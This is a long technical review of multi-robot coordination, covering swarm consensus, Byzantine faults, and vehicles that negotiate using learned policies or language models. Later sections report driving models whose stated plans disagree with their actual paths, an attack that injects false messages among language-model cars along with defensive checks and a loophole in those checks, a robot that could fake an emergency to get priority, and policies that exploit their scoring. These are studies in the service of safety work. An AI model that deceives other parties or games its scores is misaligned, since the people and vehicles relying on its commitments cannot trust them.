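|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous bundle algorithm | 100 / 98 | 35 / 9 |
| Bids based on each target's effect on the route | 97 / 70 | 18 / 3 |
| Genetic algorithm that evolves team plans | 100 / 100 | 5 / 4 |
| Planning by predicting teammates' choices | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Each robot calculates the whole team's assignment | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

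The bundle algorithm probably did poorly because the robots sent only the entries that had changed. A lost change to a list may go uncorrected for a long time, whereas a lost position report is replaced by the next one. Sending full lists regularly should help, but it would increase traffic.

The perfect scores are weak evidence that the last method copes with poor communication, because its robots sent no allocation messages in this experiment. They all started with the same correct data and ran the same calculation. In full missions, where robots had to tell one another which targets they had reached, those using this method made an average of 1.7 duplicate visits per mission when communication was poor, compared with 1.4 for the method that predicts teammates' choices.

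These missions used a 19-by-19 grid of cells, 500 target layouts and 24 kinds of poor communication. With the bundle algorithm, the busiest robot travelled about 10% further on average than with the best method, and the team travelled 43% further in total. The 10% figure may matter more for surveillance, because the team has not visited every target until the busiest robot finishes.

Long bundles also took a long time to compute. With 50 targets and perfect communication, the bundle algorithm typically took 310 seconds to compute a complete plan in advance, while the method in which each robot calculates the whole assignment took 0.15 seconds. During missions, the bundle algorithm planned only two targets ahead and took 0.26 seconds in total for the whole team. Planning a short way ahead clearly saves computation, although the exact times depend on Lott and Honary's laptop and software.

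### Constant reallocation

Short bundles are also useful because plans go out of date. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) identifies tasks that appear or change during a mission as a main difficulty for the bundle algorithm. The convergence proof assumes that the scores stay fixed until the auction ends. If they change every few seconds, the drones may never finish the auction.

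Repeating an auction after it has finished can make the assignments unstable. Suppose drones A and B are about equally far from an area and the wind changes their scores by 2 points every minute. The area may then pass back and forth between them, with each drone turning round before it arrives. Requiring a challenger to beat the current holder by 5 points would stop this, but the team would sometimes leave an area with a drone that scores up to 5 points lower than the challenger.

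*Avoid communication outages in decentralized planning* (2011) instead proposes extending the bundle algorithm to keep the network itself working. But a drone that has to stay in a particular place to relay messages is less free to watch the areas where it would be most useful.

### Agreed areas, conflicting routes

The bundle algorithm decides which drone goes to which area, but it doesn't check whether their routes cross. If drone A is flying to area 1 and drone C to area 4, they can collide even though the allocation is valid. If they detour to avoid each other, their arrival times change, and the scores they used for their bids are no longer correct. Running the auction again may then give the drones new routes with new conflicts.

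Lott and Honary handled collision avoidance separately from task allocation. Before moving, each simulated robot announced the cell it meant to enter and waited briefly for conflicting claims. If another robot occupied or claimed the cell, it replanned, waited or temporarily set the target aside. The simulator could delay these announcements but never dropped them, even when it dropped most allocation messages. The experiments therefore show how well the robots divided work over an unreliable radio link, but not whether they would avoid collisions over the same link.

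### Planning from a formal specification

A surveillance team may have requirements that a total score cannot express. For example, a park authority might want a drone to look at area 3 at least once every ten minutes. An auction can give more points for frequent visits, but the team can still earn a high total even if no drone visits one of the areas for an hour.

Temporal logic can state the requirement exactly. The formula □◊[0,10] *w*₃ means that it is always true (□) that a drone will be watching area 3 (*w*₃) at some point within the next ten minutes (◊[0,10]). Suppose C satisfies the formula by flying round areas 3 and 4 every eight minutes. If C crashes and B adds area 3 to area 2, B's circuit may take twelve minutes. The new allocation would then break the requirement, even though it has no conflicts.

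In *Modelling and Verification of Multiple UAV Mission Using SMV*, Sirigineedi, Tsourdos and colleagues (2010) used a model checker to verify part of a cooperative search. The drones searched a 2 by 2 kilometre square divided into 400 cells. Each drone repeatedly chose one of five neighbouring cells in a fixed order of preference, avoiding threats and cells that other drones had chosen. One of the properties they checked was that a drone flies straight on if the cell ahead is free and the drone has not reached the edge.

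The researchers modelled a single drone and let threats and the other drones' choices vary freely. This kept the model small, and the result holds whatever the other drones do. But a model of one drone cannot show whether the team will search every cell or what happens if two drones choose the same free cell at the same moment. The researchers also assumed that messages arrive instantly, without errors and over any distance.

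*Distributed Continuous Aerial Surveillance by UAS Swarms Under Formal Mission Specifications* (Rastgoftar, 2026) starts with requirements for the whole team. Some drones hover as fixed anchors while the others move through a repeating series of phases, and a few take up new positions in each phase. Each moving drone steers by the positions of exactly three others. Under the specification, the drones must get close enough to their planned positions before each phase ends, rotate in a fixed order, and observe a chosen share of the area by the end of the last phase.

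The proofs show that the moving drones eventually get within any given distance of the positions set by the anchors, provided that the control settings are stable and the links remain as planned. The designer still has to make each phase long enough for the drones to get close. To achieve full coverage, the designer adds phases at the planning stage until the planned positions cover the required share.

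Rastgoftar simulated 17 drones over a 52 by 52 metre square. Each could see a circle with a radius of 2.5 metres, so together they saw at most about 12% of the square at once. The specification counts a point as covered once a drone has seen it. It sets no deadline for returning to each point and has no clause about collisions. The drones do not negotiate over their work. If a drone fails, any neighbour that steers by it no longer has the three links the specification requires.

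An auction handles such changes better, since the remaining drones can bid again, and its proof covers any number of drones and areas. The two approaches could be combined by letting a drone bid for an area only if its circuit would still meet every deadline. B would then not bid for area 3 after C's crash. The half-of-optimum guarantee might not hold under such a strict limit, and some areas might get no bids, but the operator would at least learn immediately that the team was too small.

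## Swarms with many members, some of them faulty

Each drone in an auction has a record of which teammate won each area, but a robot in a swarm of a hundred cheap robots may not even have a record of how many others there are. Robots join and drop out during the mission, and each exchanges messages only with neighbours in range. The swarm has decided once nearly all its members hold the same opinion. Because no robot makes a commitment to a particular partner, engineers cannot check commitments one by one. They have to show that the right opinion usually spreads, whatever the size of the swarm, and that a few faulty members cannot prevent this.

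### Choosing between two sites

Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues (2016), in *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots*, tested such a decision on robots 3.3 centimetres across that crawl at up to 1 centimetre per second. The robots started in a central "nest" between two sites, half of them favouring site A and half site B. The researchers made A twice as good as B. Each robot repeated a cycle:

1. It advertises its favoured site to nearby robots while wandering around the nest. It does so for 8.4 minutes on average if it has measured the site's quality as 1, and half as long if it has measured 0.5.
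2. In the last three seconds, it records its neighbours' opinions, adds its own and adopts the majority opinion.
3. It travels to the site it now favours, measures the quality and returns.

Although no robot compares the two sites, A has the advantage because its supporters advertise for longer, so other robots are more likely to hear from them.

Suppose two thirds of the robots advertising in the nest favour A, and each robot consults two neighbours. A supporter of B switches if both neighbours favour A, which has probability (2/3)² = 4/9. A supporter of A switches only if both favour B, which has probability 1/9, so B's supporters are four times as likely to switch. In the older voter model, each robot copies one random neighbour. The probabilities are then 2/3 and 1/3, so B's supporters are only twice as likely to switch.

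The majority rule is faster because it amplifies a lead, even one that B has gained by chance. In simulations based on the experiment, it was 1.89 times as fast as the voter model, and about 20 times as fast when the sites were almost equally good. The voter model was generally more accurate if fewer than half the robots started out favouring A.

Consulting more neighbours also speeds up the decision. Valentini and colleagues ran ten 90-minute trials in which each robot consulted up to 4 neighbours and ten in which it consulted up to 24, though it rarely had that many. They estimate that the swarm reached 90% agreement after 66 to 80 minutes with a limit of 4 and after 55 to 69 minutes with a limit of 24. A large majority of the robots chose the better site in all 20 trials, even though an average of 0.7 robots broke down in each. Twenty trials are too few to rule out an occasional wrong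 choice.

### Stubborn members and false detections

A robot whose motors fail while its radio still works may go on advertising the same site indefinitely, whereas one that breaks down completely stops advertising. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes a similar result from Winfield and Nembrini, who found that partial failures caused a swarm more trouble than total ones.

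Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, studied three sources of misleading opinions: stubborn robots, messages that an attacker has altered, and a robot's own unrepresentative view of its surroundings. All three have the same mathematical effect on the swarm as a whole. The effect depends on how often they determine a robot's next opinion and which site they favour.

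If the robots in a swarm copy one another's opinions, even rare disturbances can stop the swarm from deciding. When two sites, A and B, are equally good, copying converts as many robots from A to B as from B to A on average. It therefore doesn't counteract disturbances that favour both sites equally, and these keep pulling the swarm back towards an even split. When the worse site was 92% as good as the better one, copying produced a stable majority only if disturbances caused no more than about 5% of opinion updates.

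Honeybees choosing a nest use a different rule, called cross-inhibition. When robots follow this rule, a robot that hears the opposite opinion becomes undecided instead of switching, then adopts the next opinion it hears. Suppose sites A and B are equally good, and 70 robots favour A while 30 favour B. If ten from each side become undecided, 60 and 20 remain. The undecided robots then hear about A three times as often as about B, so 15 join A and 5 join B, making the split 75 to 25. With this rule, swarms still reached a clear majority when disturbances caused up to about 40% of updates in one version and 17% in another.

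The drawback is that the whole swarm can agree on the worse site. For surveillance, an even split may be better than that, because some drones are still watching the right area.

In 24 experiments with 50 physical robots, the results closely matched the models. The disturbances came from the robots' own readings of the floor colour. The conclusions about stubborn robots and altered messages rest on the mathematical equivalence, and Zakir and colleagues warn that this equivalence may hide differences in small or unevenly spread swarms.

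A false detection can do more damage than one wrong vote. If a drone's camera mistakes sunlight on a lake for flames, the drone rates the lake highly and advertises it for longer. If 100 drones each have a 1% chance of a false detection per patrol, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. TII's white paper *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety* proposes that other drones corroborate an anomaly before the error spreads. If a second drone checked each detection and its errors were independent of the first drone's, the chance of a false detection passing the check would fall to about 1%. But the same reflection could fool both cameras, so the second drone should probably use a different angle or sensor. Each check also delays the response to a real fire.

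### Checking every swarm size at once

Trials with 100 robots do not show how 30 or 3,000 would behave. Ordinary model checking cannot show this either, because the number of combinations to check grows too quickly as robots are added. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments in which checking detailed models of the robots' controllers was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

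Parameterised model checking instead tries to cover every swarm size with one finite model. It works because the robots are identical, so it does not matter which robot is in which state. Ten robots with ten possible states each have ten billion combinations, but only 92,378 if the model just counts the robots in each state. If the robots' rules depend only on whether any robot is in a given state, the model can record only which states are occupied, which gives at most 1,023 combinations for any number of robots.

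This also explains why a cutoff can exist, which *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) defines as a number of agents that is sufficient to check to establish a property for any number. For example, if a system has a cutoff of four and the property holds for four robots, it also holds for five or five hundred. Not every system has a cutoff, and no algorithm can determine for every system whether a property holds regardless of the number of agents.

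*Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) applies parameterised checking to the majority rule. The model records the share of robots in each state, so one entry of 60% for A and 40% for B can represent a swarm of 100 robots or 10,000. Kouvaros and Lomuscio wrote formulas for two main requirements: that the swarm eventually agrees and keeps to its decision, and that it agrees on the best option. They report verifying majority-rule protocols for arbitrarily large swarms.

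The result covers only average behaviour, so it leaves out the chance reversals that can lead a swarm to the wrong site. Suppose 52 of 100 robots favour A and each adopts the majority opinion of a random group of three. Each robot then has a 0.53 probability of adopting A, so the model moves to 53 supporters, and the lead keeps growing. In a real swarm the number would vary. If each robot's group were drawn independently, B would be ahead after one step about one time in four.

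It also leaves out the robots' positions, and assumes that each robot meets a random sample of the swarm and that the swarm is much larger than the sample. But Valentini and colleagues warn that the swarm can deadlock if robots with the same opinion cluster together, so they had to program the robots to mix thoroughly in the nest. Drones spread over a forest would mix much less.

Some properties hold only if the swarm is large enough. For example, 30 drones may be able to keep a whole valley in view when five cannot. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* defines an emergence threshold as a size at and above which every swarm has a given property. Their procedure either finds a threshold or establishes that none exists. The threshold it finds may not be the smallest, so a result of 200 would not show that 50 drones are too few.

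Surveillance requirements usually include a deadline and a probability, such as a 95% chance of visiting every cell within ten minutes. *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2018) presents a method for verifying such requirements and applies it to an ant-inspired algorithm for covering an area.

Statistical testing in simulation can include the positions and chance reversals that the majority-rule model leaves out, but a thousand successful runs with 50 drones do not cover a swarm of 51. The results also depend on the simulator. Valentini and colleagues ran 25,000 simulations for each setting, but they had to slow their model down by a factor of three to match the real robots. They suspect the real robots were slower because they got in one another's way.

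### When a member tells its neighbours different things

A Byzantine member may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different neighbours. The cause may be an attacker or a damaged radio. The name comes from a 1982 story by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about treacherous generals. In that story, messages always arrive, unlike those in the two generals problem, but some are false.

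Suppose drone A sends drones B and C instructions on which area to search, and B and C then send each other the instruction they received. The messages have no digital signatures, so B cannot check whether C relayed A's instruction correctly. At most one drone is faulty. The protocol must ensure that B and C go to the same area if neither is faulty, and that every non-faulty drone follows A's instruction if A is not faulty.

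| Faulty drone | B receives | C receives | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | "North" from A, "A said south" from C | Irrelevant | B goes north |
| B | Irrelevant | "South" from A, "A said north" from B | C goes south |
| A | "North" from A, "A said south" from C | "South" from A, "A said north" from B | B and C go to the same area |

When A is faulty, B receives the same messages as when C is faulty, so it must go north. C receives the same messages as when B is faulty, so it must go south, and the third requirement fails. More rounds of messages do not help, because a faulty drone can keep sending whatever an honest drone with the opposite instruction would send.

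The same argument shows that no protocol can tolerate *f* liars among 3*f* members. If one could, three drones could solve the three-drone problem by each simulating a third of the members. A group therefore needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* liars.

Four drones can agree on an instruction even if one of them sends false or conflicting messages. Drone A sends its instruction to B, C and D, each repeats it to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three versions it has. If A works correctly and D repeats the instruction wrongly, B and C each have two correct versions out of three. If A is faulty and sends "north" to B and C but "south" to D, all three end up with two norths and one south, so they all go north.

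By this count, 100 robots could tolerate 33 liars. But a liar can alter messages that it relays, so every pair of robots needs at least 2*f* + 1 separate communication routes. A robot with eight neighbours has at most eight separate routes to any other robot, so a stationary swarm of such robots could guarantee agreement only if it had at most three liars.

If messages are signed and arrive by a known deadline, three drones are enough, because B and C can prove to each other that A sent contradictory instructions and then fall back on a default. Without a known deadline, the swarm again needs at least 3*f* + 1 members. A drone cannot wait for *f* members that may never answer, so it has to act on *n* − *f* replies. Up to *f* of those may be false, and the remaining *n* − 2*f* outnumber them only if *n* is greater than 3*f*.

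These protocols make the honest drones agree, but what they agree on can still be false. If A's camera mistakenly detects a fire and A honestly reports it, the whole swarm can agree that there is a fire and fly to the wrong place.

### Voting faulty robots out

Some researchers give the swarm a blockchain, a shared record that every robot keeps a copy of. Each new block of entries contains a digital fingerprint of the previous block, so robots can detect changes to old entries. Once their copies match, they can also see whether any robot has sent contradictory reports.

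In an earlier scheme by Strobel and colleagues, robots estimated what share of a floor was white. Each robot deposited tokens to submit an estimate and earned tokens if the estimate was within 10 percentage points of the swarm's average. A robot that kept submitting bad estimates ran out of tokens and could no longer take part.

Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, found two ways to defeat this scheme when robots can join during the mission. If half the initial robots reported zero, they pulled the average so low that the scheme rejected honest newcomers. "Smart" liars could gradually drag the average down by reporting 9 points below it, just inside the public limit.

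Their alternative is a vote, run by a program on the shared record. About every eight minutes, each robot submits a list of suspects, chosen by a method the others cannot inspect. The program removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists. A newcomer can vote only after contributing a set number of valid estimates, either one or ten in the experiments.

The researchers simulated swarms of 12 robots, with ten runs for each setting. The harshest test began with 12 honest robots. Two faulty robots joined after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and two more joined whenever the swarm removed a robot, rightly or wrongly.

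- When newcomers could vote after one estimate, they voted out the honest robots, and the faulty share reached as much as 100%. The blockchain could then stall, which also stopped further removals.
- When newcomers had to contribute ten estimates, the faulty share still peaked as high as 80%. It fell below 33% in the last 15 minutes, during which the researchers added no more faulty robots.

The longer wait helps, but an attacker could still send ten honest estimates before starting to lie. Without the limit on newcomers, one attacker could join under dozens of false identities, and a bound such as 3*f* + 1 would offer no protection.

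The main drawback is that the swarm also removes honest robots. It often did so when newcomers were equally likely to be honest or faulty, especially if the faulty ones were smart. The detection method treats near-identical estimates as a sign of collusion, but honest estimates also become more alike as the swarm approaches the right answer. In surveillance, the swarm would lose a working camera each time it removed an honest robot.

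Zakir and colleagues also tested eight physical robots in a 1-square-metre arena, with one run for each of four settings. The size of the swarm fell much as it did in simulation. The four runs show that the system works on real hardware but are far too few to estimate how often it removes the wrong robot.

### A swarm that splits in two

Honest drones can also end up with different plans if a ridge or a gap in the formation splits the swarm into two groups that cannot communicate. If seven drones are on one side and five on the other, and each group votes, the seven may choose the northern area and the five the southern one. Each drone receives only opinions that match its own, so it cannot detect the disagreement from them.

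A blockchain of the type that Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues simulated can prevent conflicting decisions because it works only while more than half of the robots authorised to add blocks are taking part. If all 12 drones are authorised, the group of seven can continue and the group of five cannot. After a six–six split, neither group can make a new decision. The majority requirement protects consistency but sacrifices liveness.

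When a network split divides a surveillance swarm into two groups, waiting to reconnect is often the wrong choice, as it is when the drone that won an area at auction goes silent. Both groups could instead continue with temporary plans that cover the whole area. Ledgers such as SwarmDAG, which is designed to tolerate network splits, can help combine their records afterwards. The drones still need a rule for choosing between the two plans, such as adopting the larger group's plan. Until every drone has switched to the chosen plan, their routes may cross, so collision avoidance cannot depend on a shared plan.

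More robots can make splits less likely. In a simulated arena of 15.4 square metres, robots could communicate only within 13 centimetres, and 12 honest robots struggled to estimate the share of the floor that was white. When the researchers added an honest robot every two minutes until there were 30, the error fell almost to zero. But adding robots during a mission can also allow faulty ones to join.

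## Vehicles that negotiate with learned policies or in natural language

Engineers write the rules that robots in a swarm follow, so researchers can examine those rules. Some newer vehicles learn to negotiate instead. One approach is reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. Engineers call what it learns a policy. Another approach is to give each vehicle a large language model, trained on huge amounts of text, so that the vehicles can send each other sentences and act on the replies.

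*LangCoop* (2025) argues that natural language would let vehicles with different sensors and software cooperate with one another and with human drivers without a shared protocol in advance. However, the earlier proofs depended on such a protocol.

### Conventions that only training partners share

Driving policies often learn through self-play, in which copies of a policy practise together in simulation. The copies can pick up conventions that work only with each other. Suppose cars from one training run brake briefly at a junction to let another car go first, while cars from a second run brake briefly just before going first themselves. Each group drives well on its own. But when a car from the second run brakes, a car from the first takes this as an offer to go first, and both enter the junction.

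*OvercookedV2* (2025) reports a similar result in a cooperative cooking game for testing such policies. Agents that had trained together signalled by putting an ingredient on the middle counter. The signal failed with unfamiliar partners, and some agents stalled or kept delivering the wrong recipe.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports a simulated driving experiment in which researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for giving way to an emergency vehicle (pull over to the right) and another on Indian rules (pull over to the left). The two copies failed to make way together in 31 of 40 simulations. This shows that mismatched rules can cause failures, but GPT-3.5 is an old model and the researchers chose the conflicting rules deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often such mismatches would arise.

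Engineers can look for such mismatches with cross-play, which pairs policies from separate training runs. *ConventionPlay* (2026) puts the scores of all the pairs in a matrix. If each policy scores well with a copy of itself but badly with the others, the policies have probably learned incompatible conventions.

This does not always happen. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested driving policies from five independent training runs and found that they did about as well with one another as with copies of themselves. However, all five runs used the same training method, and rival manufacturers would use different ones. Human data can help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), adding 30 minutes of human driving to about 60 years of simulated experience improved coordination with stand-ins for human drivers.

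Policies may also learn the wrong behavior because the score omits something. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found that their policies exploited the scoring at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

### Driving agents that talk

*CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can negotiate in traffic. In the CARLA driving simulator, the cars had to overtake a stopped truck using the opposite lane, merge onto a highway, or leave one by crossing a stream of traffic. In each case, another car could communicate and change its plans.

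Every half second of simulated time, each agent received a written description of what its car could detect and any recent messages. It then produced a driving command, such as "slow down", and a message in unrestricted English. The agents used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date.

Some agents had no practice, while others practised for up to 60 runs and then reflected on their mistakes individually. In Cui and colleagues' own method, the agents debriefed together after a failure and agreed on a strategy for next time. The table gives the percentages of agents that collided and that succeeded in risky situations; the rest ran out of time.

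| Method | Overtaking: collided / succeeded | Merging: collided / succeeded | Leaving: collided / succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice, silent | 90 / 7 | 100 / 0 | 33 / 66 |
| No practice, talking | 88 / 12 | 67 / 33 | 53 / 47 |
| Individual reflection, silent | 33 / 37 | 15 / 84 | 33 / 67 |
| Individual reflection, talking | 56 / 43 | 20 / 80 | 54 / 46 |
| Joint debriefing, talking | 3 / 96 | 7 / 93 | 18 / 81 |

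Agents that could talk often did worse than silent ones. Agents that had reflected individually collided more in all three tasks when they could talk, though they also succeeded slightly more often in overtaking. Agents that debriefed together and could talk while driving did best. Cui and colleagues did not test agents that debriefed together and then drove in silence, so some of the improvement may come from planning together beforehand rather than from the messages. When the researchers arranged the merging traffic at random, the debriefed agents collided 24% of the time, compared with 9% for silent agents that had learned from stored corrections.

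The agents also needed about 10 seconds of real time for each half-second decision, so the simulator had to wait for them. Cui and colleagues then trained a much smaller model to imitate the successful runs. It took 0.14 to 0.20 seconds per decision in these three tasks and collided in 10%, 0% and 3% of cases. But it could be far too cautious, succeeding only 14% of the time in a safe version of another overtaking task.

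### Several proposals instead of one

Cars that each propose a single plan can keep insisting on it. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoLMIN*, had each car suggest several. Their system works as follows:

1. When the cars' intentions conflict, a language model on each car suggests several actions for its own car, with requests or replies to the others.
2. A conventional planner turns each combined plan into future positions for every car.
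3. The system scores the plan. Safety counts for 50%, progress for 20% and the cars' willingness to carry out the plan for 30%. The planned positions determine the safety and progress scores, and a language model gives the score for willingness.
4. If a plan scores at least 0.85, the cars adopt it. If not, they get feedback and try again, for at most three rounds.

In ten kinds of CARLA scenario, the cars succeeded 13% of the time without negotiation, 54% when each proposed one action, and about 80% with the full system. With pedestrians and cyclists added, the full system's success rate was 67%. The models were small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

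The share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from 34% with a baseline negotiator to 86%, but the average negotiation time also rose, from 8.1 to 9.5 seconds. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers about 140 metres in that time. The cars kept driving under a separate controller while they negotiated, so an agreement may be out of date by the time they reach it.

Shorter messages would reduce delays. *MIND-CAVs* (2026) estimates that a car could send a structured request to a roadside computer and get an acceptance in 0.34 seconds, or a revised plan in 0.69 seconds. These figures combine measured computing speeds with published radio delays, so they don't come from a test of the whole system.

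### Teams of robots and drones

Language models can also divide up work. In Yu, Xie and colleagues' *DynaHMRC* (2026), a team that can include a drone, a wheeled robot and a robot arm negotiates in stages. Each robot describes what it can do and bids to be leader. The robots elect a leader, which proposes how to divide the work. They then carry out their tasks, report problems and revise the plan. This resembles the contract net, except that the robots explain their bids in sentences and can adjust when the goal changes or a teammate drops out.

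Robots can fail to work together even when the work is divided sensibly. *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) describes a task in which robots had to find targets and carry them to medical bays. A 70-billion-parameter language model planned for the team during the task. It gave reasonable search commands but could not keep the carriers synchronised, and never completed the task.

Surveillance adds the problem that the job never finishes. *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model directing a team stopped actively monitoring after it had covered the area once. Its instructions also kept getting longer, and its reasoning got worse as the number of robots and targets grew. The paper's solution hands some robots to a conventional multi-robot protocol and gives the model the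 age of each observation.

### Why the earlier checks do not carry over

The junction protocol of Casimiro and colleagues has four main messages, so a model checker could try each one at every point. A model checker could not try every message in natural language, because even a 1,000-word vocabulary allows 10⁶⁰ different 20-word sequences.

Those four messages also have exact meanings. GRANT obliges a car to stay out of the junction until the other has left. By contrast, a car in an example from Huang and colleagues announces, "I can slow down to let other vehicles pass." This could be a promise, an offer that needs a reply or just a description of what the car can do. Descriptions of position can be ambiguous too, because "the car on the left" may be on another driver's right. After their debriefings, Cui and colleagues' agents settled on short signals such as "hold" and "go" because they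 had trouble understanding longer messages.

Kamali and colleagues could check their platoon program because its beliefs and plans were explicit. A language model has billions of numerical parameters instead, and nobody can list its states or point to the rule that makes it fulfill a commitment.

A proof about one version of a model may not apply to the next. Cui and colleagues found that, even without an update, what their agents had learned could become corrupted unpredictably during training, so they let each method restart up to three times.

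*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers almost never certify that a group will still reach agreement once a language model can change its members' roles or links. Such groups can still be tested in simulation, but this gives limited assurance. Cui and colleagues' small model had no collisions in 90 merging runs, too few to rule out an occasional crash.

### Saying one thing and doing another

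A negotiated promise is useful only if the vehicle's planned path matches it. Researchers have tested this mainly on single cars, by comparing a model's explanation with the path the model produces.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) examined 155 scenes in which the driving model Alpamayo-1.5 stated that it would move left or right. The planned path went in the stated direction in 71 of them, no better than chance. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), even the most consistent model failed to carry out at least one of its stated actions in half of the scenarios.

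These models generated the statements to explain their own driving. If a car sent such a statement to another car as a commitment, the receiving car would be relying on text that has little connection with the sender's steering.

The text can also conflict with what the car detects. *Commit2Drive* (2026) reports tests of ORION, a driving model that both detects objects and answers questions about them. Its answers about whether there was a hazard contradicted its own detections in 12.9% of frames. In the disagreements that the researchers could score, the written answer was wrong 84% of the time.

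A monitor could compare the words with the path while the car is driving, but this is hard. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) points out that a model's reasoning usually refers to things in the scene, while its path is a list of coordinates. To check "I will stop behind the white van", the monitor has to find the right van.

### False messages

In *SafeCoop*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an attacker alters the messages between cars. Four cars using the language model GPT-4.1-mini drove through 32 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. Their driving score, which combines progress with penalties for collisions and other violations, was 55.9 with unaltered messages and 34.7 without communication. False messages, for example about fog or other vehicles, lowered it to 30.3, below the score without communication.

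Most of this drop came from cars that did not finish. They completed 43% of their routes instead of 72%, while the average number of collisions between vehicles hardly changed (0.55, compared with 0.51). When Gao and colleagues randomly blocked messages, the number of vehicle collisions rose to 1.49, compared with 1.04 without any communication. The cars had probably come to depend on the missing information.

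The researchers then added three checks. One looks for harmful content, another compares each message with what the receiving car can detect, and the third compares it with earlier messages and other cars' reports. The checks raised the score under false messages to 51.3. However, each check gives a rating from 1 (trustworthy) to 5 (suspicious), and the system rejects a sender only if the average is above 2.5. If a message is rated 5 for conflicting with the car's sensors but 1 on the other two checks, the average is 2.3 and the car accepts it.

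A vehicle may also lie about something other vehicles cannot observe. In *GameChat* (Mahadevan, Zhang and Chandra, 2025), two robots discussed who should go first through a doorway or intersection. The robot with the more urgent task, such as taking someone to hospital, went first every time, compared with half the time without the discussion. But the conversation contains no proof of the emergency, so a robot could probably get priority by making up an emergency.

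### Ending the conversation in a typed commitment

The main proposed remedy lets the models talk freely, but their conversation has no effect unless it ends in a typed commitment, a short record whose fields have fixed meanings. Conventional software then accepts or rejects the record.

Suppose car A wants to turn left and car B offers to wait. The commitment might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Check by car B's software |
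|---|---|---|
| Parties | B promises A | Both cars are in this negotiation |
| Action | Stay out of junction 14 | The action is on the permitted list |
| Start | Immediately | B can still stop in time |
| End | When A has left the junction | B can detect this with its sensors |

B is travelling at 15 metres per second and can brake comfortably at 3 metres per second squared, so it needs 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to stop. If it was 60 metres from the junction when the models began exchanging messages and the exchange took two seconds, it is now 30 metres away. That is too close to stop comfortably, so the software rejects the commitment, even if it was sensible when B's model suggested it.

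B's software must run these checks before it sends the acceptance, because A may enter the junction as soon as it arrives. After that, B's planner may choose only paths that keep the promise, and a runtime monitor checks that the car follows them. The checks should use facts from the car's sensors, not the model's account of them. *Commit2Drive* takes this approach within a single car. The decision in words limits which paths the car may choose, but the system calculates those limits from what the car has detected.

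This makes verification manageable again. A model checker can treat the language model as a component that might send anything at any time, much as Kamali and colleagues allowed messages to arrive in any order. If the checking software is safe even then, updating the language model cannot invalidate the result.

This works only if the software can reject unsafe plans. In Huang and colleagues' system, a plan with a safety score of 0.7 can still reach the threshold if it scores 1 for both progress and willingness, since 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.85. If no plan reaches the threshold after three rounds, the cars adopt the best one.

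### Evidence for typed commitments

*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested typed commitments with pairs of agents in the video game Minecraft. In one task, agent A has an order for a crafting table, but only agent B knows which of them should build it. A has to hand over planks if B should build the table, or the finished table if A should. Without communication, an agent choosing between two equally likely tasks like these can be right at most half the time.

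Each proposal uses a compact code to list the sender's steps and the steps it requests from its partner. The partner can accept, reject or make a counter-proposal, and a rejection creates no commitment. Fixed rules check that both sides agree on what they will exchange and in what order. Once the game confirms that B has received the planks, A has met its commitment and B must do the rest of the work.

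Small models with 0.8 billion parameters succeeded as often with this code as with free-form messages, and the median time to reach a commitment fell by 68%. The code was faster mainly because it was brief, since a wordier structured format with the same fields was nearly as slow as free-form messages. When the agents committed to several steps at once, their success rate on unfamiliar types of task rose from 91.3% to 98.1%.

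Zhu and colleagues record separately whether the agents formed a commitment, whether they kept it and whether the original task succeeded. Both agents can keep a commitment perfectly and still build the wrong thing. These results are good evidence that models can negotiate in a checkable format without losing much, but not evidence about collisions, since Minecraft agents can stand still while they decide what to do.

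*GameChat* addresses something closer to a traffic problem, in which two robots must pass through a doorway one at a time. Their conversation can only end with one robot as the leader and the other as the follower. A conventional planner then sends the leader ahead at full speed and slows the follower just enough to arrive as the leader leaves. If both robots are 1 metre long and 10 metres from the doorway, the follower travels at 10/11 of full speed. The planner also applies constraints that prevent collisions, whatever the language models wrote.

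Local vetoes also seem to help larger teams. The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which robots with their own language models spent many rounds repeating similar proposals. A single central model was quicker but overlooked conflicts. Letting each robot check the central model's plan gave the highest success rate in all four simulated tasks, but it required more calls to the models.

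### Safe but stuck

Because the checking software can prevent bad agreements but not produce good ones, the cars stay stopped if it rejects every proposal. In Huang and colleagues' lane-change tests, an older driving model called LMDrive had the best safety score, 0.95 out of 1, but completed only 30% of its routes and never fully succeeded. The researchers attribute this to cars giving way too readily. Their own system also got stuck sometimes, and in one run it covered just 4% of the route before time ran out.

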